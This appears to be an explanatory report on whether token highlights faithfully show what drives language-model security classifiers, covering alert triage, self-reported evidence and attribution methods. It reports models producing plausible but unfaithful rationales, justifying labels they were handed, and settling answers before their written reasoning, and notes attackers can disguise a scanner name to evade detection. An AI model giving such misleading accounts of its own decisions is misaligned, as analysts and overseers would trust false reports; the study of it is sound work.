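# Do highlighted log tokens show what drives a language model's security decision?

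## What is a highlighted log entry, and what would make the highlight faithful?

A highlighted log entry is a line from a computer log in which software has marked certain words, numbers or symbols as the reason for a security label such as "malicious". Language models now assign such labels, and the people who must decide whether an alarm is real see the highlights. A highlight is faithful to the degree that it marks what the model's decision depended on, so even a highlight that looks sensible can be unfaithful.

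### Log entries and alert triage

Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define a log as a record of events on an organisation's machines, networks and cloud services. Each entry describes one event, such as a login or a program crash. Here is an invented but typical entry from the program that handles remote logins on a Linux server:

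`Dec 05 03:42:11 web01 sshd[2211]: Failed password for root from 203.0.113.7 port 51022`

A log line mixes English with identifiers and numbers. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on language models for log analysis, calls such text semi-structured and notes that logs arrive in enormous volume and change format as the software changes. A language model reads the line as tokens, which are often fragments of words, numbers or single symbols, so the address 203.0.113.7 becomes several tokens. The review does not count network packets as logs, but much of the evidence on security highlights comes from web requests and network messages. Here, "security record" covers logs, packets, web requests and network messages once they are text for a model to classify.

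Large organisations monitor their records from a security operations centre (SOC), where detection tools raise an alert when a record matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how junior analysts then triage the alerts. They check each one against other information, such as threat reports and the importance of the machine involved, discard the false alarms and pass the rest to more experienced colleagues.

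Most alerts that security analysts review do not come from successful attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analysed 115 million network alerts collected over four years at a security operations centre (SOC) that protects a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The tools there raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine. About one alert in ten thousand came from a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. The supercomputing centre runs an unusually open research network, so the proportions will differ at other SOCs.

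A label alone is of limited use to an analyst. A failed attack on a patched server and a successful break-in are both malicious, but only the break-in needs an emergency response. When the trigger is benign, the fact that explains the activity is often not in the record. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, and one manager described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. To clear such an alert, an analyst has to know what in the record triggered it and then find out whether that has an innocent explanation.

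Practitioners also want to make the decision themselves. Most of those Thurner and colleagues interviewed preferred tools that assist with triage to tools that automate it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding low-level data, and they kept the authority to decide. In *SoK*, a survey of explanation methods in security, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) argue that alerts should come with reasons so that analysts don't have to trust the model without evidence. Their example is a port scan, in which an attacker tries many network entry points in turn. A model that flags the scan deserves more trust if its explanation includes a large number of short connections with few successful logins.

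### Three kinds of security classifier

The source of a highlight depends on the classifier that assigns the label. One common design uses an encoder, a language model that reads the whole record at once and turns it into a list of numbers. An output layer converts these numbers into a probability for each label. Engineers fine-tune the encoder by adjusting its parameters on labelled records. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, fine-tuned a compact encoder called DistilBERT to sort messages in Modbus, a protocol for controlling industrial equipment, into "normal" and "critical". This type of classifier outputs probabilities, not words, so a highlight has to come from an attribution method, which computes a score for each token from the model's outputs or internal values.

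Kong and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, without fine-tuning it. Their first prompt described the model's role, explained the message fields and included a few examples. The model returned a label, a confidence figure and a one-sentence rationale. In a second prompt, they gave it the message and the label, now fixed, and asked for the tokens that supported the label. This highlight is self-reported because the model writes it as text. The confidence figure is also text, and Kong and colleagues treat it as uncalibrated, so a reported 0.9 may not mean that the model is right nine times in ten. GPT-4o and DistilBERT had similar accuracy, with 98.4% and 97.4% on one dataset and 98.2% and 99.7% on the other.

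The remaining design needs no examples of attacks. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin (2026), in *X-WAD*, trained two language models only on web requests labelled "normal", so that the models learned which tokens usually occur where. Their detector flags a request when the average surprisal of its tokens, a measure of how improbable they are under the trained model, is too high. The highlight colours each token by its own surprisal. In one flagged request, the highlight fell on `../../etc/passwd`, an attempt to reach a system file, in the Referer header, which normally holds the address of the previous page. Because this kind of detector responds to rarity, it may also flag requests that are unusual but harmless.

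### Correctness, span validity, plausibility and faithfulness

Someone who calls a highlighted alert "right" may mean any of four properties. Correctness concerns only the label, and means that the classifier's label matches the true one. Checking this requires somebody to supply the true labels, and those can be wrong. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin estimate that about 13.8% of the requests in SR-BH2020, a widely used public benchmark dataset, are mislabeled. Yang and colleagues point out that failed attacks and benign triggers make the labels even less clear. A wrong label can also come with a good reason. The nightly backups had the size, encryption and late hour one would expect of a theft, so a highlight on those features could be both sensible and faithful even though the alert was false.

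Span validity means that every highlighted string occurs word for word in the record. It matters for self-reported highlights because a language model can write a string that isn't there. In the Modbus study, every string that GPT-4o cited passed. The test establishes little, and Kong and colleagues fairly call it a "syntactic grounding check". Their messages have only a few fields, such as direction, function code and payload length, so a highlight on the direction field would pass for any message, whether or not the classifier used the direction.

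A highlight can also fail the span validity check and still point to the right place. One request in SR-BH2020 contains `%7C%7Ccat+%2Fetc%2Fpasswd`, in which the percent codes stand for punctuation. A model that reported the decoded text, `||cat /etc/passwd`, would identify the attack but fail the check, because that exact string is not in the request.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of the other two properties, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper's example of an explanation that is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful comes from a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator produces the sort of reason a person would give,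 but nothing in its training ties that reason to the model whose decision it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the reader acts on it. If the classifier responded to something else, an analyst who rules out the highlighted cause and closes the alert has checked the wrong thing.

The *MOLOT System Card* (2026) describes the opposite case, an implausible highlight that reveals something true about the model. MOLOT classifies software packages from a text listing of what their code does. An earlier version labelled a malicious package benign with a confidence of 0.9995. The attribution method SHAP assigned the largest contribution to `session`, a fragment of a file name, which no analyst would accept as a reason to call a package safe. It looks like a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has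 nothing to do with the attack. The developers removed the file name from the input and retrained the model, which then labelled the package malicious with a score of 0.833. This result is consistent with the file name having caused the error, but does not prove it, because retraining changed the whole model as well as the input.

Experts cannot tell whether a highlight is faithful just by looking at it. Bhusal and colleagues ran seven attribution methods on a sequence of ten distributed file system log events that a neural network had flagged as anomalous. Three of the methods gave the most weight to the first event, a routine message that a block of data had arrived. Others counted the same event as evidence against an anomaly. A security expert with more than ten years' experience was surprised to see the event ranked so high and thought it should not have been chosen at all. The expert's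 judgment shows that the highlight was implausible, but it does not show whether the network relied on the event, because the expert knew about file systems and could not see how this network reached its decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation, because that measures plausibility. They also rule out comparison with the correct answers, since a wrong decision needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. Checking whether people work better with the explanations doesn't test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model made its decision.

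Testing whether a highlight is faithful requires running the model. The usual approach is to rerun the classifier with the highlighted tokens deleted, which measures comprehensiveness, or with only those tokens kept, which measures sufficiency. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be strictly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model's computation and loses information, so the two will differ somewhere. They call instead for judging faithfulness by degree, which may vary between tasks and even between inputs.

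*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that even a faithful highlight can mislead people if they infer more from it than the method establishes. A highlight might mean that removing the token would change the label, or only that the token raised the score, and most displays use the same colour for both.

### An invented request

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that a web server receives this request:

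```
GET /download?file=../../etc/passwd HTTP/1.1
User-Agent: sqlmap
```

The path string `../../etc/passwd` (A) directs the server out of its download folder to retrieve a file that lists the machine's user accounts. `sqlmap` (B) is the name of a program that scans websites for weaknesses in how they query databases. Both attackers and authorized security testers use it. A real model would split each string into several tokens, but the example treats each as one. The classifier outputs a probability that the request is malicious and labels it malicious if that probability is above 0.5. An engineer removes A alone, B alone, and then both, and records the probability each time.

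| Strings left in the request | Probability of "malicious" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.97 |
| A only | 0.94 |
| B only | 0.95 |
| neither | 0.10 |

The classifier correctly labels the original request malicious. A highlight on either A or B would have span validity and would strike most analysts as plausible, but its faithfulness is in doubt. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, using heat maps as explanations assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. The figures in the table do not fit this assumption well, since either string alone produces most of the rise in probability.

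It matters which of the two tokens drove the decision, because the highlight affects what the analyst does next. If B is highlighted, the analyst will naturally ask whether the company's own testers were running a scan that day. If A is highlighted, they will want to know whether the server sent the file. The highlight also affects how people judge the detector. The sender of a request chooses the User-Agent text, so an attacker can replace `sqlmap` with the name of an ordinary browser. Someone who thought B was the whole reason for the decision would expect the detector to miss the disguised request.

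## How does a language model report which parts of a record mattered?

A language model can report its reasons only by writing more text. To obtain a self-reported highlight, an engineer adds an instruction to the prompt, such as "copy the strings that support your label exactly as they appear in the record", and specifies an output format with named fields. For the invented web request containing `../../etc/passwd` and `sqlmap`, the model might return:

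```
{"label": "malicious",
 "evidence": ["../../etc/passwd", "sqlmap"]}
```

Software reads the fields, searches the request for the two strings and colours them.

The alert-triage prompt in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tells the model to return a verdict, a confidence figure, a summary of at most two sentences and, as evidence, a list of event IDs rather than strings. Software can easily check an event ID against the alert, but each ID marks a whole event, so an analyst cannot tell whether the command, the account or the time of day mattered.

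### Finding the quoted strings in the record

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three ways for a model to mark parts of a text. The model can rewrite the whole text with tags around the chosen parts, give their positions as numbers, or return the strings for software to find in the text. Numbered positions did badly because models count characters poorly. When Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, marked the names of people, places and organisations, its F1 score was 27.7% with positions, 81.7% with returned strings and 82.8% with tags. F1 falls both when the model marks wrong characters and when it misses right ones. None of the four test tasks used security records.

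Copying goes wrong because models tend to tidy up what they copy. In one test sentence, Llama returned the name "Saint - Gaudens" without the spaces around the hyphen, so the search found nothing. Log entries are full of odd spacing, percent codes and misspelt commands that a model might correct in the same way. Software can accept near matches, but this is risky in a log, where 203.0.113.7 and 203.0.113.17 are different machines. For percent codes, it is safer to also search a decoded copy of the record, keeping track of which original characters each decoded character came from.

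A string may also occur more than once, as `../` does in `../../etc/passwd`. Semin and colleagues asked models for an occurrence number along with the string. On an artificial search task with many repeats, this raised Llama's score from 48.5% to 86.5%. It made no clear difference for names or translation errors, which rarely repeat.

In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) have a model copy the text and put tags around the chosen parts. To prevent copying errors, software blocks every token at each step that would neither continue the copy nor form a valid tag. Of 255,312 outputs, 0.022% failed because the model ran out of space or never finished its reasoning. With the same prompts but no blocking, 34.6% of the copies differed from the original. When models instead returned a list of strings with some surrounding context, software could not find 8.5% of them,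 and enforcing the output format did not help.

This method requires control over the model's choice of tokens, which a chat service that returns only text does not give. It also guarantees only that the marked text occurs in the record. On four of the six datasets, the models marked the right text less accurately with the constraint than when they returned a list. An analyst who sees a string that is not in the record knows that something went wrong. The constraint removes that warning by forcing the model to pick a string that is in the record.

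Tokens also make the highlight harder to test. A model may read `passwd` as two tokens and write it as one, so software has to match the highlight to the record by characters rather than token numbers. A highlight can also begin or end inside a token. In Štulc and Drchal's translation data, 22% of the marked errors began or ended inside a word. A tester who deletes such a highlight must either delete the whole token, which removes too much, or delete only the highlighted characters, which changes how the remaining characters split into tokens.

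### What can affect what

Most language models write from left to right. They choose each token using the prompt and the tokens already written, and they do not go back. Let *r* be the prompt with the record in it, *y* the label and *e* the written evidence. The probability of a given label and evidence is then

- label first: P(*y* | *r*) × P(*e* | *r*, *y*)
- evidence first: P(*e* | *r*) × P(*y* | *r*, *e*)

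In label-first output, the model writes the evidence after choosing the label, so the evidence cannot have affected the label. The evidence may still be faithful, because the same tokens in the record can drive both, but the format does not ensure this. The instruction to give evidence does come before the label and can change it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the general objection that asking a model to explain itself may influence its decision. A detector that has to quote evidence may therefore label some records differently from the same model asked only for a label.

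Committing to an answer early can also reduce a model's accuracy. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer maths problems before showing its working, and its accuracy fell by up to 67% in relative terms. The accuracy of LLaDA, a diffusion model that refines all parts of its output together, fell by at most 14%. In a diffusion model of this kind, the order of the text does not show which parts of it influenced which.

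Another method is to fix the label first and request the evidence in a second call, as Kong and colleagues did in the Modbus study. This is convenient for testing because changing the second prompt can't change the label. But when a model writes the label and evidence in one response, the later tokens can draw on internal values from the moment it chose the label. In a separate call, the model receives only the record and the word "malicious", so it has to justify the label with little information about how it was reached.

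A language model can justify a label it was given as if it had reached that label itself. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the security company CrowdStrike to judge alerts from Windows computers. When the model mislabelled a training alert, they gave its original version the correct label and asked for an analysis that cited specific field values. The prompt forbade any mention of having been told the answer. Another model then scored how much each text read like independent analysis, and the researchers kept those that scored at least three out of five.

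Evidence-first output allows the evidence to affect the label, but the whole record is still in the prompt, which is why *r* remains in P(*y* | *r*, *e*). The model could quote `../../etc/passwd` and then output "malicious" because of `sqlmap`. It may also have computed a label internally before it wrote anything, and then selected evidence to fit it.

Researchers look for such early decisions with probes, simple classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal values. The probe in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the values from just before the reasoning starts. It averages them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", then uses the difference between the averages to predict the answers to new questions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call an external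 tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the internal values toward the opposite decision, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new choice in its written reasoning.

How early a probe can detect the answer depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe on DeepSeek-R1 predicted answers to general-knowledge questions well above chance before the reasoning began, but on harder science questions its accuracy rose only gradually during the reasoning. On an artificial puzzle in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe at the end of the prompt was right 17.8% of the time, no better than its baseline of 18.0%. Spotting an obvious attack string is probably more like answering the general-knowledge questions, though none of these studies used security records.

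*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) made a more direct comparison, which also gives little support to evidence-first prompts. On tasks such as finding which of two sentences defies common sense, explanations written before the answer were no more faithful than those written after it, perhaps because the models did not need to reason before answering.

Output fields do not always appear in the order the engineer intended. *Multimodal Structured Generation* (2024) named its fields `1_reasoning` and `2_answer` to keep the reasoning first, because an older software library sorted output fields alphabetically. The same sorting would move `verdict` from first place to last in the alert-triage format described above. Many current models also write a reasoning trace before the formatted answer, so the label follows a long analysis even if it is the first field.

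### CEF-Log and OpenSOC-AI

CEF-Log is a prompting method for web server logs. Kneip, Le-Khac and Nguyen-Le (2026), in *Sample-Efficient LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Web Server Logs with Forensically Explainable Reasoning*, based it on the way forensic investigators read a request. The prompt takes the model through five steps:

1. Check the HTTP method and the address for suspicious paths and encodings.
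2. Decode the request's parameters and look for injected commands or altered fields.
3. Examine the headers, including cookies and the User-Agent.
4. Compare the findings with known types of attack.
5. Ask whether a legitimate user could have sent the request, and whether it belongs to a longer attack.

CEF-Log demonstrates the steps with four worked examples, each containing a request, an analysis and a label. With Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, it reached an F1 score of 0.98 on CSIC 2010, a public dataset of web requests, though the paper's abstract gives 0.99 and another table gives 0.97. The same model scored 0.73 without examples and needed 40 ordinary labelled examples to reach 0.98. These tests were small, with five samples of 100 requests each. On a new dataset, built from the logs of a volunteer fire department's website with some synthetic attacks added, CEF-Log found every attack and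 had an F1 score of 0.96.

In the worked examples, the reasoning comes before the classification, but the output format lists the record number, then the label, then a short summary of the reasoning. If the model follows that order and writes no separate reasoning trace, it has already given the label when it writes the summary, and the five steps can affect the label only as part of the prompt.

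Kneip and colleagues require each explanation to refer to the parts of the log entry that influenced the classification. A forensic expert rated 20 of the explanations on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.65 for Gemini and 4.55 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These ratings measure plausibility, and the study did not test faithfulness. Some of the explanations could not be shown by highlighting a single log line. For example, when a request tried to run a file from an earlier break-in, Claude's explanation cited the earlier attack in record 66.

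In *OpenSOC-AI*, Garware and Zisad (2026) fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 450 log entries. The model fills in separate fields for the threat type, a code for the attack technique, the severity, a risk score, the evidence and a recommendation, in that order, so this is a label-first design. In their worked example, the log entry contains `id=1 OR 1=1--`, an attempt to manipulate a database query, and the User-Agent `burpsuite`, a security testing tool. The evidence field reads "OR 1=1-- pattern in GET parameter; user-agent 'burpsuite'". Software would have to separate the copied strings from the commentary before highlighting anything.

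The output in this example cannot establish that the model combines several signals rather than just matching a keyword, though Garware and Zisad take it as a sign that it does. Either string might have been enough on its own, as in the invented request, and they did not test this by removing the strings. The evidence also doesn't fully support the model's label, "SQL Injection -- Union", because a union attack uses the database keyword `UNION`, which is not in the entry. On 50 test entries, the model got 68% of threat types and 58% of severity ratings correct, but the study did not score the evidence field for accuracy or faithfulness.

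The same researchers later found that their scoring software could hide correct answers. In *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), they retrained the model and used two parsers, programs that extract the fields, on the same 50 outputs. The strict parser looked for `THREAT_TYPE`, but the model had written `Threat Type`, so the parser found no threat types and reported 0% accuracy. A more tolerant parser reported 76%. The parsers agreed on severity accuracy, at 58%, because that field name has no underscore. Garware and Zisad attribute the gap in threat-type accuracy to the field names. However, the tolerant parser also merged subtypes into broad categories. Wrong subtypes had been among the most common errors in the original study, so the merging probably accounts for some of the 76%.

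A similar parsing error could distort a faithfulness test in either direction. If the parser misses the evidence field, the tester deletes nothing, so the label stays the same and the highlight looks unfaithful. The highlight will look faithful if the parser instead misses the label after the deletion and the script counts a missing label as a changed one.

### When reasoning makes the label certain

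Khanna and colleagues' alert classifier writes its reasoning before its label. They trained it on 388,336 human-labelled alerts, and it reached 82.6% accuracy on new ones. In one example, a Windows service had started PowerPoint, and the alert flagged this as process injection, a way of hiding malicious code inside another program. The model's reasoning included the legitimate launch sequence, how common the program was, and a figure of zero for the share of detections confirmed as threats. The model then labelled the alert benign. An analyst might find the launch sequence the most convincing reason, but the zero could have been enough on its own to produce the label.

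There is some reason to suspect that simple figures matter a lot to the model's decisions. When Khanna and colleagues optimised the prompt for accuracy alone, it became a set of numerical cut-offs, such as calling an alert benign if the prevalence was 70 or more, and reached 87.5% accuracy on validation data. They wanted reasoning that analysts could use, so they also began scoring prompts for broad and flexible reasoning, and accuracy fell to 72.0%. Later training brought it back to 87.7%. The final stage of that training rewarded the correct label in the correct format, but did not check whether the reasoning described how the model reached that label. The model may have relearned similar cut-offs while writing about launch sequences. Khanna and colleagues did not test for this, or for whether the model's reasoning was faithful more generally.

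The reasoning also made the confidence scores unreliable. When a model outputs only a label, the probability it gives that label can serve as a measure of confidence. Here the reasoning already contained the verdict, so the model gave the label a probability near 1 whether it was right or wrong. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports related behaviour on school maths problems, where models that read a finished chain of reasoning mostly took the answer stated in it without retracing the steps.

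Khanna and colleagues trained a second model, the calibrator, to recover a usable score. It read the alert, the reasoning and the label, and estimated the probability that the label was correct. At the strictest setting, the system identified 64.8% of the benign alerts, compared with 21.8% for a model that output only labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage, because only 90.8% of the alerts it called benign at that setting were benign, compared with 98.3% for the label-only model.

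Near-certain labels make some faithfulness tests less informative, namely those that measure how far the label's probability falls when a tester removes the highlighted tokens. Suppose the classifier for the invented web request wrote its reasoning before its label. If a tester deletes `../../etc/passwd` from the request but keeps the old reasoning, which still concludes "malicious", the probability will barely move whether the highlight is good or bad. If the model writes new reasoning for the edited request, the probability will again be close to 1 for whichever label that reasoning supports. The test can then detect a changed label, but not a decision that has become much less firm.

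The calibrator does not solve this problem because it is a separate model that judges whether a verdict is correct, so a fall in its score may show what the calibrator relied on rather than what the classifier did. A tester could instead have the classifier reason many times about each version of the request, original and edited, and compare how often its verdict is "malicious". This is feasible, since Khanna and colleagues sampled eight answers per alert to check their model's consistency, but testing each deletion would take many runs of the model instead of one.

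## How do attribution methods compute a highlight from the model?

Attribution methods score tokens either by running the classifier on altered copies of the record or by using values inside the network. Below, F(*x*) is the classifier's output for record *x*, such as the probability of "malicious".

Measuring a token's contribution requires comparing the record with a version in which the token is absent, and "absent" can be defined in several ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, conclude that every method depends on such a choice and that readers can learn little from a highlight without knowing which choice was made. The invented web request shows how much the choice can matter. It contained the path `../../etc/passwd` (A) and the scanner name `sqlmap` (B), and its score was 0.97 with both strings, 0.94 with only A, 0.95 with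 only B and 0.10 with neither.

### Removing one token at a time

The simplest method deletes each token in turn and records how far the score falls:

*a*ᵢ = F(*x*) − F(*x* without token *i*)

Removing A leaves the model's score at 0.95, so A gets an attribution of 0.02. Removing B leaves it at 0.94, so B gets 0.03. Both strings look unimportant, but removing them together lowers the model's score to 0.10. Removing tokens one at a time misses a token's importance when another token can have the same effect on the score.

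How important a deletion looks also depends on the scale of the score. Many implementations use log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretch differences near 0 and 1. Removing A takes away 2% of the total rise in probability but 9% of the rise in log-odds, so the same deletion looks about four times as important in log-odds.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a record, one starts with all the scored tokens removed, puts them back one at a time and notes how much the score rises with each. A token's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. With two strings there are only two orders:

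| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.94 − 0.10 = 0.84 | 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03 |
| B, then A | 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The two values add up to 0.87, the full difference between 0.97 and 0.10. For *n* tokens the formula is

φᵢ = Σ *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*! × (v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over every set S of tokens that excludes token *i*, *s* is the number of tokens in S, and v(S) is the score when only the tokens in S are present. The number of sets doubles with each token and passes a million at 20 tokens, so software usually works from a random sample. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, sampled 2*n* + 1 sets when they applied the method to language models. SHAP, which produced the `session` highlight in MOLOT, is a family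 of techniques for computing or estimating these values.

The value of v(S) depends on what replaces the missing tokens. They can be replaced with a fixed filler, with tokens from other records, or with tokens from only those records that match on everything still present. Sarpong and Commey point out that the last two options agree only if the tokens are statistically independent, which log tokens rarely are. For example, `passwd` is very likely to follow `../../etc/`, so filling the gap from matching records would often put `passwd` back, and the score would hardly change.

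One-token removal and Shapley values give different results for the invented request because removal tests whether the decision depends on a token when everything else stays in place, while Shapley values divide the whole rise in the score among the tokens. The removal result is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether attackers can escape detection by hiding the name `sqlmap`, since the score would still be 0.94 without it. Shapley values are more useful to an analyst who wants to see all the evidence for an attack, since they are high for both strings.

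Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods can disagree even when all are applied correctly, but errors can also cause disagreement. A Shapley estimate from too few samples is inaccurate, and a poorly chosen filler can distort every score.

### LIME

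LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single record. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe the general recipe:

1. Make many copies of the record, each with a random selection of tokens removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Find one weight per token such that adding up the weights of the tokens still present predicts the score as closely as possible.

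LIME runs the language model on copies of a log record with different tokens removed, then fits a linear model that predicts the score from the tokens that remain. Copies that resemble the original more closely have more influence on the fit. The linear model gives each token a weight, and these weights are the highlight. LIME assumes that, close to the original record, each token adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others.

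The invented request breaks this assumption. A linear model with a constant term, fitted to the four versions with equal influence, gives A a weight of 0.43 and B a weight of 0.44, the same as the Shapley values. But it predicts a score of 1.175 for the full request, which is impossible for a probability. If the version with neither string has almost no influence because it is furthest from the original, the weights fall to about 0.02 and 0.03, as in one-token removal. LIME can therefore give A and B either large or near-zero weights, depending on how quickly a version's influence falls with its distance from the original.

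### Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient methods work inside the network, where each token is an embedding, a list of numbers. The gradient of the score measures how fast F would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for each token:

*a*ᵢ = Σ *x*ᵢₖ × ∂F/∂*x*ᵢₖ

This would be exact if the score rose in a straight line from an all-zero embedding to the real one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where it fails. A function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, although the input produced the entire rise. The same can happen with a classifier whose attack score is already near its maximum.

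Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *x*′, such as all-zero embeddings, to the actual record. For each number in the embeddings,

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The scores then add up to F(*x*) − F(*x*′), a property called completeness. The method assumes that the baseline fairly represents "no information" and that the points along the path are meaningful inputs to the model, even though the embedding of `passwd` multiplied by one half is not the embedding of any token.

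To illustrate both methods with the invented request, let *a* and *b* measure how much of strings A and B is present, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The score 0.10 + 0.84*a* + 0.85*b* − 0.82*ab* then matches all four values in the example. At the full request, gradient times input gives A 0.84 − 0.82 = 0.02 and B 0.03. Integrated gradients, which average the gradients over the path from 0 to 1, give 0.43 and 0.44. A real network need not follow such a smooth formula, but the example shows why plain gradients tend to agree with one-token removal when either string is sufficient on its own.

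Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and actual inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole result to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values split the result equally, because the function stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

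Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the tokens. If *z*ⱼₖ is the contribution of unit *j* to unit *k* in the next layer, the relevance R of unit *j* is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (*z*ⱼₖ / Σₘ *z*ₘₖ) × Rₖ

where *m* runs over all the units that feed *k*. LRP assumes that a unit's share of the input at each layer is a fair measure of its responsibility for the final score. Practical versions adjust the rule for different types of layer.

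Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks whose outputs are identical for every input, because the method depends on how the network is built. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP does not have this problem. Sarpong and Commey say that a common version of LRP gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input in some simple networks. In those networks, agreement between the two methods would not independently confirm a highlight.

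### Cost and access

Many companies offer their models only through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns the output. Through the API, an engineer can change the record and run the model again, but cannot see the gradients or other internal values.

| Method | Work for a record of *n* tokens | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| One-token removal | *n* + 1 runs | Yes, if it returns probabilities |
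| Shapley values | 2ⁿ runs if exact; 2*n* + 1 in Parcalabescu and Frank's sampling | Yes, if it returns probabilities |
| LIME-style linear model | One run per copy; 32 to 256 copies in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests | Yes, if it returns probabilities |
| Gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | No |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | No |
| LRP | One forward pass and one modified backward pass | No |
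| Attention weights | No extra run if the software saves them | No |

If an API returns only text, the score can be the share of "malicious" answers over repeated runs. The same score works for a classifier that reasons before it labels. Removing one token at a time from a 60-token record takes 488 runs, with eight answers for each version, including the original. With eight answers, the smallest change the score can show is 12.5 percentage points, far more than the 0.02 and 0.03 in the example.

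### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are the cheapest source of a highlight because a transformer, the usual design for a language model, computes them anyway. In each layer, every position *i* collects information from the positions it can see. The weight it gives to position *j* is

αᵢⱼ = exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ₘ / √*d*)

where **q** and **k** are lists of *d* numbers that the network computes for each position. The weights for position *i* add up to 1, and the layer uses them to mix a further list of numbers, the value vector, from each position. A model has many sets of weights, called heads, in each layer. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which looks for hidden triggers in language models, averages the weights over all heads and layers and then adds up the attention each token receives. Using the result as a highlight assumes that a token with more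 attention had more effect on the label.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this assumption on older recurrent networks, which read text word by word and had a single attention layer on top. The attention weights matched other measures of importance only weakly. On film reviews, their average rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of removing one word at a time, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

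Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", yet the score was the same. They concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" would be misleading.

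Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. The network had learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each text, without requiring that any trained model would produce the replacements. A film review averages 179 words, so there are many weights to adjust to find another combination with the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

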